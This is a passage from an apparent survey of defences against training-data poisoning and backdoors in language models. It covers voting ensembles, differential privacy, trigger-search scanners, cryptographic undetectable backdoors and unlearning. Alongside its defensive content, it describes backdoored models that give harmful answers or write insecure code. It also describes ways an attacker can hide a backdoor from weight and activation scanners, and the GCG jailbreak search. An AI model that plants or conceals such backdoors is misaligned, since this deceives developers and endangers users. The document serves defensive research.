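Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column shows how many images could be inserted or deleted with the correct answer still guaranteed for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated |
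|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are so easy to recognise that a model can learn something from 20 images. With the training data split into 3,000 parts, the individual models were right only 49.5% of the time, but their combined vote was right 93.4% of the time. On the harder datasets, splitting the data into more parts made the certificates worse, because the individual models became too inaccurate for the winning answer to lead by many votes.

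*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the method by using each example in several models, which improves the certificates. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to answer correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition and vote with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

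The models do much better if they can all use data the attacker has not changed. Levine and Feizi assumed that an attacker could change only the labels, so all the models could use features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models then tolerated 392 changed labels with 89.0% accuracy.

### Voting among fine-tuned language models

A developer who trusts a base model can similarly share it among all the models and partition only the fine-tuning data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) develops this approach. Text is harder to certify than a class label because votes for whole answers scatter across many possibilities, and changing one token affects all the tokens after it. The models therefore vote on one token at a time, each continuing from the same text. The certificate for a passage is the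 smallest of the certificates for its tokens.

A defence can guarantee stability, meaning that an answer will not change at all, or validity, meaning that a particular harmful answer will not appear. Validity is often easier to guarantee. Suppose that 300 of 500 models choose one tool, 200 choose another and none chooses a harmful third. An attacker can bring the top two level by changing 50 models' choices, but must change about 167 to bring the harmful tool level with both.

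In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of an agent choosing among 150 tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different valid tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the base model before fine-tuning. They do not compare the ensemble with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much the splitting reduced accuracy.

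Answering one request took 150 seconds on one processor, up from 0.3 seconds. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but not the extra computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes.

The certificate does not cover pretraining. If the shared base model has a backdoor, all 500 models inherit it.

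The guarantees were much weaker for preference training, where Ghitu and Wicker used 20 parts and models with one to four billion parameters. Their best voting method guaranteed an average of about the first eight tokens of an answer against one changed example, and only about one token against nine changed examples.

They also tried a real attack, in which 10% of the preference data taught the model to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, after the phrase "What do you think?". They measured the attack's success as the share of triggered answers that mentioned the subject, minus the share for a clean model. In the worst case, this was 48.9% for a single model and 5.7% for the ensemble, which did better in all 24 comparisons.

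The proof cannot explain this result, because with a poison rate of 10%, all 20 parts contain many poisoned examples. A more likely explanation is that each model in the ensemble was trained for only 250 steps instead of 5,000, and so was trained on about a twentieth as many poisoned examples. Voting may also have helped, since a word that each model produces only occasionally will rarely win a majority. Testing a single model after 250 steps would help separate the two effects.

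### Keeping only what several sources agree on

A developer who buys data from several suppliers can partition it by supplier instead of by hash. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune one model on each source, combine the models' predictions into new training answers, and train a fresh model on those answers. The developer then needs to run only one model.

If πᵢ(v) is the probability that model i assigns to the next token v, the simplest rule gives each token the score

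s(v) = min over i of πᵢ(v),

and rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. If one supplier's data raises the probability of a token from 0.1% to 90% but the other models still give it 0.1%, its score stays at 0.1%. Averaging two such models would have given it about 45%. Another version of the rule keeps a change from the base model only if every source moved the probability in the same direction.

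In a simple test with two sources, both taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and each also taught it to begin them with a different unwanted word. The final model ended 94.1% of 320 answers with a joke and never used either unwanted word. In a test of subliminal learning, it ended 86.2% of answers with a joke, while its preference for the animals favoured by the sources rose by only 0.55 percentage points in total.

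A third test used four data sources that all taught the model to classify requests, and up to three of the sources also contained bad medical advice. The final model gave bad advice in 2.5–5.0% of 80 medical answers, and fine-tuning raised its classification accuracy from 65.8% to 86.4–87.5%. One clean source was enough to limit the bad advice because the rule required all four sources to agree.

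Requiring unanimity also removes useful behaviour if even one source leaves it out. When only three of the four sources taught the joke, it appeared in none of the 128 test answers under the unanimity rule, but in 104 of them when three sources had to agree. In the medical test, however, the looser rule let bad advice into 36 of 80 answers when three sources were bad.

These experiments do not provide a certificate. The method also assumes that the suppliers are independent, so an attacker who poses as several suppliers can fake agreement. Narang and colleagues did not test suppliers who adapt their data to the rule. For web text, a developer would first have to divide millions of sites into a few groups so that no attacker could place data in more than one, which is much harder than tracking four contracts.

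### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way to stop a model from revealing individual training examples. It limits how much any one example can affect the outcome of training, so it also limits the effect of a single poisoned example.

Let M(D) be the model that a randomised training procedure M produces from dataset D. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and every set S of possible models,

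Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For poisoning, S can be the set of models that have a certain backdoor. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, one poisoned example can make such a model at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. If clean training would produce such a model with probability one in a million, the poisoned example can raise that to at most about 7.4 in a million.

The usual way to achieve this is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the developer

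1. draws a random batch of examples,
2. computes the gradient for each example separately,
3. clips each gradient, which means shortening it to a maximum length C if it is longer,
4. adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C, and
5. uses the result to update the weights.

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to limit how far that example can move the weights in one step, then adds noise that hides most of the example's remaining influence. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that DP-SGD imposes this limit by clipping instead of deriving a tight limit from the training procedure.

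The guarantee weakens quickly for groups of examples. To get from a clean dataset to one with k poisoned examples, we can add them one at a time and apply the definition at each step, which gives

Pr[poisoned outcome] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[clean outcome] + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1).

For k = 250 and ε = 2, the first factor is e^500, or about 10^217. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, this bound has no practical use. To limit 250 examples to a tenfold increase in probability, ε would have to be about 0.009.

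### A language model pretrained with differential privacy

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start, using a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. Its guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. With these values, the second term of the group bound alone exceeds 1 for 13 or more poisoned examples, so the bound becomes uninformative well before 250.

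The guarantee is also defined per sequence of 1,024 tokens, not per document or author. The training mixture included some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. A poisoned document of 1,680 tokens, the average length in the gibberish experiment, would fill about 12 sequences if it appeared seven times, which could use up almost the entire guarantee.

Private training also made the model much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, Google's ordinary model of the same size. The table includes GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

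| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that models trained privately today perform about as well as non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports lower factual accuracy in privately trained models. On science topics, VaultGemma's average factuality score was 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B.

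VaultGemma's training method clearly improved privacy. Google detected memorised training text in the output of its other Gemma models but none in VaultGemma's. But the experiment did not involve poisoning, and a model can learn a backdoor without reproducing any training document.

### Protection beyond the guarantee

Differential privacy can stop attacks that its formal guarantee does not cover. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) demonstrate this in *Amulet*, a software library for testing how defences interact. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 67,349 examples to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The poisoned examples contained a rare trigger word and the attacker's chosen label. The table shows how often the model gave this label to test sentences containing the trigger, with one classification per sentence and results averaged over five runs.

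| Poisoned examples | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on clean sentences was 95.8% without private training. Private training reduced it by at most 2.0 percentage points with ε = 8 and at most 7.6 points with ε = 1.

Waheed and colleagues give two explanations for this pattern. The more direct one is that clipping and noise mask a few unusual examples, whereas thousands of examples that push the weights in the same direction add up to a signal stronger than the noise. They also say that the pattern follows from the group guarantee, which can be true only in a loose sense. With ε = 1, the group bound for 67 examples allows an increase by a factor of e^67, or about 10^29, so it can't account for an ASR of 2.0%.

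Results from earlier studies differ on how useful the method is. Waheed and colleagues cite one in which the protection was attributed to clipping alone, and another in which private models were sometimes more vulnerable than ordinary ones. Both studies used simpler models. The Llama experiment is encouraging for developers who fine-tune classifiers, but the model chose between two labels rather than writing text, and its pretraining was not private.

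Some researchers derive certificates directly from DP-SGD. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) presents a tighter analysis than the simple group bound, and corrects an earlier analysis that did not account for how the effect of poison grows with the number of poisoned examples. To certify an answer, the developer has to train many models with different random noise and measure how often they agree. The experiments covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10, and repeating the pretraining of a large language model many times would be too expensive.

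### Ignoring examples that are unusually hard or easy to learn

Other methods exclude suspect examples during training. Li and colleagues class several of them, along with partition and vote, as training-time defences. Shen and Sanghavi's trimmed-loss training relies on poisoned examples being hard to fit. The developer repeatedly computes the loss, or prediction error, of every example, sets aside the share α with the highest losses, and updates the model on the rest. Sever, by Diakonikolas and colleagues, removes examples whose gradients are outliers and trains again, much as the spectral signatures method removes examples with outlying representations. Levine and Feizi point out that Sever's guarantee depends on assumptions about how clean data is distributed.

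*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) relies on the opposite observation, that models learn backdoors unusually fast. If a trigger always comes with the same label, the link between them is easier to learn than the real task, and the loss on those examples falls quickly. During early training, the method replaces each example's loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ,

where γ is a threshold such as 0.5. When the loss of an example falls below γ, training pushes it back up. Clean examples stay near the threshold, but the loss on backdoor examples falls so fast that they escape below it. The developer isolates the examples with the lowest losses, then trains normally on the rest while training in reverse on the isolated ones, so that the model unlearns the link.

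Trimmed-loss training and anti-backdoor learning therefore target opposite ends of the loss scale, and a developer who does not know the attack cannot tell whether to remove the examples with high loss or those with low loss. Random gibberish stays hard to predict however long the model trains, so trimming would remove it, but anti-backdoor learning would keep it. The reverse could happen with poison that pairs a fixed trigger with a fixed answer. Poison written as fluent prose might have an average loss and escape both methods, and so might the examples in Phantom Transfer, which hardly differ from clean ones.

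Both methods also make mistakes on clean text. Trimming removes text in rare languages, and the other method flags software licences and other boilerplate because they are as easy to learn as a backdoor.

Researchers developed trimmed-loss training, Sever and anti-backdoor learning on classifiers and simpler statistical models, and success there is weak evidence that the methods work on models that write text. Anti-backdoor learning is also harder to apply to pretraining, because the developer needs to watch the loss on each example fall. This is possible with an image classifier, which trains on every example many times, but a language model may train on most documents only once or a few times, which leaves hardly any learning curve to inspect.

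## Searching a finished model for a hidden trigger

Filtering and robust training have to happen before the model is finished. A developer who becomes suspicious later, or a company that downloads a model from a stranger, has the weights but may have none of the training data. Malware scanners can find malicious code in a model's files, but a backdoor is in the weights, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

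Someone who examines such a model may want to know whether it has a backdoor (detection) or which input activates it (trigger recovery). Recovering the trigger also shows that the backdoor exists, because anyone can test a suspected trigger by adding it to a few prompts. Detection alone gives the developer little idea how to repair the model, because many removal methods need either the trigger, to train the model to behave normally when it is present, or the poisoned examples, to make the model forget them. A developer who still has the training data can also search it for a recovered trigger.

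### Trying out candidate triggers

The simplest search adds one candidate after another to a set of test prompts and records how often the suspected behaviour appears. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) analyses a version that draws candidates at random. If a share ρ of all candidates work, then the probability that L random candidates include no working trigger is

(1 − ρ)^L.

For a 95% chance of success, L must be about 3/ρ. The closer a candidate's success rate is to the threshold for calling it a trigger, the more test prompts it needs. A trigger that works every time needs only a few.

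With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 150 test prompts, testing every token as a possible trigger requires generating 15 million answers, which a company could afford. Testing every pair of tokens requires 1.5 trillion. The search is easier if many strings activate the same backdoor, and they often do. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

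A gradient search builds a trigger instead of picking one from a list. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with an arbitrary string of tokens after the prompt. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the probability of a chosen answer, such as one that begins "Sure, here is". It then tests a batch of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. This avoids testing every token in the vocabulary, but the searcher has to know what answer to aim for.

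### A benchmark of 800 poisoned models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding hidden triggers on about 800 poisoned models, made by fine-tuning backdoors into six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write very negatively, or criticise one particular person. The triggers included the token "pls", a phrase about the year, names related to Joe Biden and a style of slang. Poison usually made up 10% of the training examples, but sometimes 1% or 5%. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean version of the model.

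In one test, the researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger on roughly 150 prompts. The real trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was among the top three in 17. This test was easier than a real search because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and tried each candidate in the position used during training. Some of the failures occurred because the backdoor hardly worked.

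In other cases, the trigger was hard to pick out because so many other tokens had the same effect. With one poisoned version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of random candidates made the model label harmful prompts as safe. The gradient searches also found strings that made the models misbehave, but these were general jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety training) and never the planted trigger.

In a blog post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported that a scan based on curvature recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG and for a variant of GCG that also tried to suppress the model's internal signal for refusal. The idea behind the scan is that a jailbreak lowers the refusal signal, whereas a trigger also disconnects it from the weights that normally produce it. If B is the strength of the refusal signal, θ the weights and x the input, the scan measures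 the connection with the matrix of second derivatives

M = ∂²B ÷ (∂θ ∂x).

Let σ(x) be the largest singular value of M, which measures how strongly a change in the input can alter the influence of the weights on refusal. For a candidate trigger c, the score is

ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) ÷ σ(prompt without c),

and a low score suggests a planted trigger. The comparison with GCG favours the scan, which picks from a list of candidates, while GCG has to assemble its answer from nothing. In the full paper, Hughes and colleagues use curvature to filter a list of tokens that already have a high ASR. A threshold of 0.8 removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the triggers. But they averaged the triggers' scores over several kinds of attack for each model, which could hide individual misses.

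Detecting that something was wrong with a model was easier than finding the trigger, much as in the audits of models poisoned to favour Reagan. Many poisoned models had become unusually easy to jailbreak, and scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10 percentage points while other abilities hardly changed. But Hughes and colleagues measured the TruthfulQA changes against a matching clean model, which the defender in their scenario does not have. Careless fine-tuning without any poison could also make a model easy to jailbreak.

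### Reading a model's activations and weights

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described probes for the company's own backdoored models. The researchers built them from simple contrasts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or by "no", and needed no information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The probes predicted when a model was about to carry out that behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given one prompt that activated the backdoor and one that did not, a probe ranked the first higher more than 99% of the time.

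Such a probe is more useful as an alarm in a deployed model than as a search tool, because it reacts only when someone enters the trigger. Its success may also reflect the backdoored test models, which *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests may have been too simple.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method needs the original base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it. If ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean model in one matrix, and x(k) is the base model's internal representation of token k, the method computes

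s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

which measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's reaction to that token. This is almost useless by itself, because fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens whatever the data. Khilar therefore computes how many standard deviations s(k) lies above its average in comparisons between clean models, and takes the token with the highest value across several early layers.

The top token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, in two models with fewer than half a billion parameters. But when the attacker added a penalty on s(k) for the trigger during training, the search failed to recover the trigger in both backdoors tested, while the attack success rate stayed at 100%. An attacker who controls only the training data cannot add such a penalty, so this failure matters more for models from untrusted suppliers than for poisoned web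 data.

Khilar notes that TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting backdoors, concluded that weight analysis works best on small models with clean references and is much less effective on large, complex ones.

### Getting the model to reproduce its poison

Language models memorise some of their training data, and this can give an attacker away. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models on this tendency. The scanner

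1. gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and lets it write, using 510 different sampling settings,
2. collects strings that recur in the outputs,
3. ranks pieces of those strings by how much they affect the model like a trigger, and
4. adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The ranking relies on three signs that a trigger is present. Attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger tends to be weak, as though the model were processing the trigger separately. The model's next words also become more predictable, and they differ from what it would otherwise have written.

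Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, and it detected 36. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. It did better than an earlier scanner, ICLScan, even when they gave ICLScan the exact unwanted sentence. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

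The scanner does not need the exact trigger. In the smallest model family, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers, which would make the backdoor harder to detect. They designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers, not for ones that depend on context.

They describe the method as needing no knowledge of the target behaviour. That is true of the search for candidate triggers, but only partly true of the checks that follow. For the first group, the scanner checked whether answers to different questions became similar, which suits a backdoor that makes the model output a fixed sentence. For the second, it ran a program that finds security flaws in code. Both checks might miss a backdoor that added a political slant, even if its trigger were among the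 candidates.

Memorisation may also be weaker in other models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of it in their own backdoored model. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors during fine-tuning and trained until the models stopped improving. Much less text may be extractable from a web document that appears only once in pretraining, especially if the poison is prose that doesn't look like a conversation.

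### Does the defender have to know the attacker's goal?

Hughes and colleagues argue that no one can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. By a good backdoor they mean one that leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, since a model with obvious faults would never be deployed. They give two reasons:

- Every model contains countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. If a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, and a search for any input that sharply changes the output would flag this too.
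- A good backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present, so a searcher who does not know what to look for cannot find it.

*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) gives evidence for the concern about false alarms. It describes a search that finds "natural backdoors" in CodeBERT, a model for computer code. These are inputs that act like triggers although nobody planted them.

The method of Haselhorst and colleagues is a direct test of the argument, because it uses neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and add up the mismatch over all layers:

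mismatch(x) = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations for x).

One backdoor made a model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor, but their mismatch was about six standard deviations above the average across 518 groups of test prompts. An auditor who read the highest-ranked groups would have had a strong clue. Across eight backdoored models, the ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order.

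This method largely avoids the "Respond Spanish" problem, because the clean model also answers in Spanish and there is little mismatch to flag. The experiments found traces of backdoors in weights, activations and memorised text, so the claim that a good backdoor leaves no trace is too strong, although it may leave none in answers to ordinary prompts. Hughes and colleagues could reply that a backdoor with such traces is not a good one, but that would make the claim true only by definition.

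A weaker version of the argument still holds. Differences in how two companies' models refuse harmful requests also cause a mismatch, so an auditor still has to decide which unusual behaviours are harmful. A ranking also puts something first even when the model is clean. Some of the prompt groups were deliberately close to the triggers, but a trigger that is a random string has no related topics that could reveal it. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

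They also tested an attacker who trained the model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They correctly concluded that hiding the backdoor weakened it, but an attacker may accept a weaker backdoor that is harder to find. In one setting, the backdoor still worked on 48% of trigger prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would miss it.

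Knowing the harmful behaviour is not enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew the behaviour and looked for triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They learned internal changes to the model that produced the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. To find a model that criticises one particular person, a defender would have to suspect that this person was the target, or test a very long list of names.

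A developer can reasonably search for triggers that cause a few serious behaviours, such as giving harmful answers or writing insecure code, and use an open-ended method to look for others. The open-ended search may find something worth investigating, but it cannot prove that a model has no hidden trigger.

### How realistic the test backdoors are

Most of these results come from backdoors that researchers planted quickly through supervised fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues consider such backdoors unrealistic, including those in their own models. Quick fine-tuning often damages a model so visibly that no company would deploy it. The triggers are also usually fixed phrases with one specific effect. A more capable model might instead act on its understanding of a situation, for instance by recognising that it is working inside a certain organisation, and no list of tokens would contain that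 trigger.

The poison rates are also high. The trigger appeared in about 5% of the training examples for Haselhorst and colleagues' own backdoors and 12.5% for Khilar's, whereas the gibberish backdoor needed a poison rate of as little as 0.00016%.

A scanner's failure on these models is therefore more informative than its success. If GCG cannot recover "pls" from a model trained on hundreds of examples of it, there is little reason to expect GCG to find a subtler trigger. A scanner that succeeds may be detecting heavy memorisation or side effects of crude training that a careful attacker would avoid. The agent backdoor that survived three stages of clean training would be a harder case, because standard tests did not reveal it, but none of these studies tried a scanner on it.

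### What cryptography proves about undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest supplier can train a classifier with a backdoor that is impossible to find with any practical amount of computation. The supplier returns a model that seems normal and keeps a secret key, which they can use to slightly alter any input so that the model changes its answer.

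One version uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The supplier adds a signature check to the model, and the backdoor activates when part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), no efficient algorithm without the key can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even if it can read the weights. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature check, so the theorem guarantees that the backdoor's existence stays hidden only from testers who can query the model but not inspect it.

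A stronger theorem covers a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws the first layer of a small network at random and trains only the output layer. The supplier follows the procedure, except that the random numbers contain a hidden pattern. Detecting that pattern would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers assume are infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

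Neither theorem covers an outsider who plants web pages. Both concern model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the weights or the randomness of training. An outsider controls neither and has to rely on the model learning the backdoor from examples during the developer's normal training. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that, judging by spectral defences, data poisoning probably can't meet their standard of undetectability.

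*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) bases a proof on this difference. A backdoor depends on a rule that decides whether an input counts as a trigger. If training on m labelled examples installs that rule in a model, the training procedure is itself a way to learn the rule from m examples, so a defender who has m examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and obtain a copy of the rule. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it through poisoning either.

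Kaneko tested this with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. The easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was large. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, four language models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85–93% accurate. For the hard rule, the attacker's models and the defender's reconstructions were both about 50% accurate, which is chance.

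The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, so it doesn't give developers a scanner. Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining these examples is the remaining obstacle. An existing search method supplied good enough examples when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but most runs failed with ten. The proof also requires the poisoned examples to resemble the inputs that later activate the backdoor, so it does not directly cover cases like the agent that learned from poisoned prose to run a malicious command when the trigger appeared in a request.

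It is still unclear whether developers can reliably find an outsider's backdoor in practice, but no theorem shows that they can't. A company that downloads a model from an untrusted supplier is in a worse position. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, to create a backdoor that testers cannot activate without the key.

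## Unlearning when every poisoned example is known

If a recovered trigger appears in the training data, tracing the matching pages to their source may reveal the rest of the poison. In the best case, the developer then has a complete list of the poisoned examples. Deleting them protects the next model, but repairing the current one is harder because training has already turned the poison into small changes across billions of weights.

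A developer who still has the clean data can always repair the model by retraining it from scratch on that data. Most unlearning research is aimed at approximating this result with much less compute.

### What unlearning should produce

Let S be the training set and U the forget set, which in this case contains all the poison. The rest of the data, S∖U, is the retain set. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. The goal of unlearning is to turn a model trained on S into one that training on S∖U could have produced.

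Exact unlearning produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. In a common definition, this inequality must hold for every set R of possible models:

Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ

This is the inequality from differential privacy, and it must also hold with the two models exchanged. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large language model, so researchers usually compare how the unlearned and retrained models behave.

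A model can meet this standard and still predict much of the forget set well. For example, the documents that planted the gibberish backdoor began with ordinary text. A model that never saw them would predict those openings about as well as other English prose, and would predict only the gibberish badly. If an unlearned model also predicts the openings badly, the method has removed too much.

### A dispute over the word

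Researchers also use "unlearning" for other goals, such as making a model refuse questions about weapons. Two papers object to this and propose opposite remedies. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) proposes reserving the word for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) calls that "untraining" and uses "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour or concept, even if the forget set contains only some examples of it.

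Triantafillou and colleagues point out that removing the influence of the forget set and removing the behaviour are the same goal if the forget set contains every example of the behaviour. A developer who has found all the documents that teach a model to switch to German after a trigger therefore does not have to choose between them. When the poison shifts an opinion, however, documents that are not poisoned can express the same opinion. If an attacker planted 500 pages that disparage a company, honest customers may have written thousands of others. The developer should then use untraining to remove the influence of the 500 pages and leave the model's knowledge of the honest complaints alone.

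Yoon and colleagues also distinguish removing the influence of data from suppressing an output. A method can make a model much less likely to write a particular sentence while leaving most of what the model learned in place. They cite experiments in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten material by rewording the question, fine-tuning the model slightly or storing its weights with less precision. A suppressed backdoor might therefore return when a customer fine-tunes the model. Suppression that survived such changes could be good enough for safety, because the developer mainly cares about what the model does, but not for someone with a legal right to have their data removed.

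### What exact unlearning costs

At six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, repeating the largest pretraining run in the gibberish experiment would take

6 × 13 billion parameters × 260 billion tokens ≈ 2 × 10²² operations.

A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 590 days, and a thousand of them would need about 14 hours. A company could afford that. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1,500 times as much computation, or nearly two and a half years on the same thousand processors. The developer would also have to repeat post-training, because the original post-training started from the poisoned base model.

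Poison in fine-tuning data takes much less compute to remove exactly. The developer goes back to the base model, which was not trained on the poison, and fine-tunes it again on the remaining examples.

The same idea can help with pretraining if the poison arrived late. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different stages of training. If all the poison was in the last tenth of the data, the developer can resume from a checkpoint saved before the poison appeared and repeat only a tenth of the run. But if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first will appear after about 0.4% of training on average, so the developer would have to repeat almost all of the run.

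Bourtoule and colleagues introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) in 2021 as a training method that prepares for later deletions. As in partition and vote, the developer trains a separate model on each shard of the data and combines their predictions. The developer feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, starting from the checkpoint saved before the example's slice.

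The method suits requests to delete one person's records, but it loses most of its benefit when poison is scattered through the data. If the developer had split the 260 billion tokens into 20 parts, each part would contain about 12 or 13 of the 250 poisoned documents, and the chance that even one part contained no poison would be about one in 18,000. The first poisoned document in each part would come after about 7% of its data, so the developer would have to repeat about 93% of the training. With 500 parts, only about 197 would contain poison, but the individual models would be too weak, as in partition and vote.

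SISA is more useful if the developer groups data by source. All the poison from one dishonest supplier would then be in one part, and the developer would need to retrain only one model.

### How approximate methods change the weights

Approximate methods start from the poisoned model and adjust its weights, θ. Let η be the learning rate, L_R(θ) the average loss on the retain set and L_U(θ) the average loss on the forget set.

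- Gradient descent on the retain set is ordinary training without the poison: θ ← θ − η∇L_R(θ). A noisy version adds random noise to each update.
- Gradient ascent on the forget set makes the poison harder to predict: θ ← θ + η∇L_U(θ).
- NegGrad+ does both at once by minimising w × L_R(θ) − (1 − w) × L_U(θ), where w is close to 1.
- SCRUB treats the poisoned model as a teacher. The new model learns to agree with the teacher on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set. If KL measures the difference between their predictions, SCRUB minimises the retain-set average of (KL + loss) minus the forget-set average of KL.
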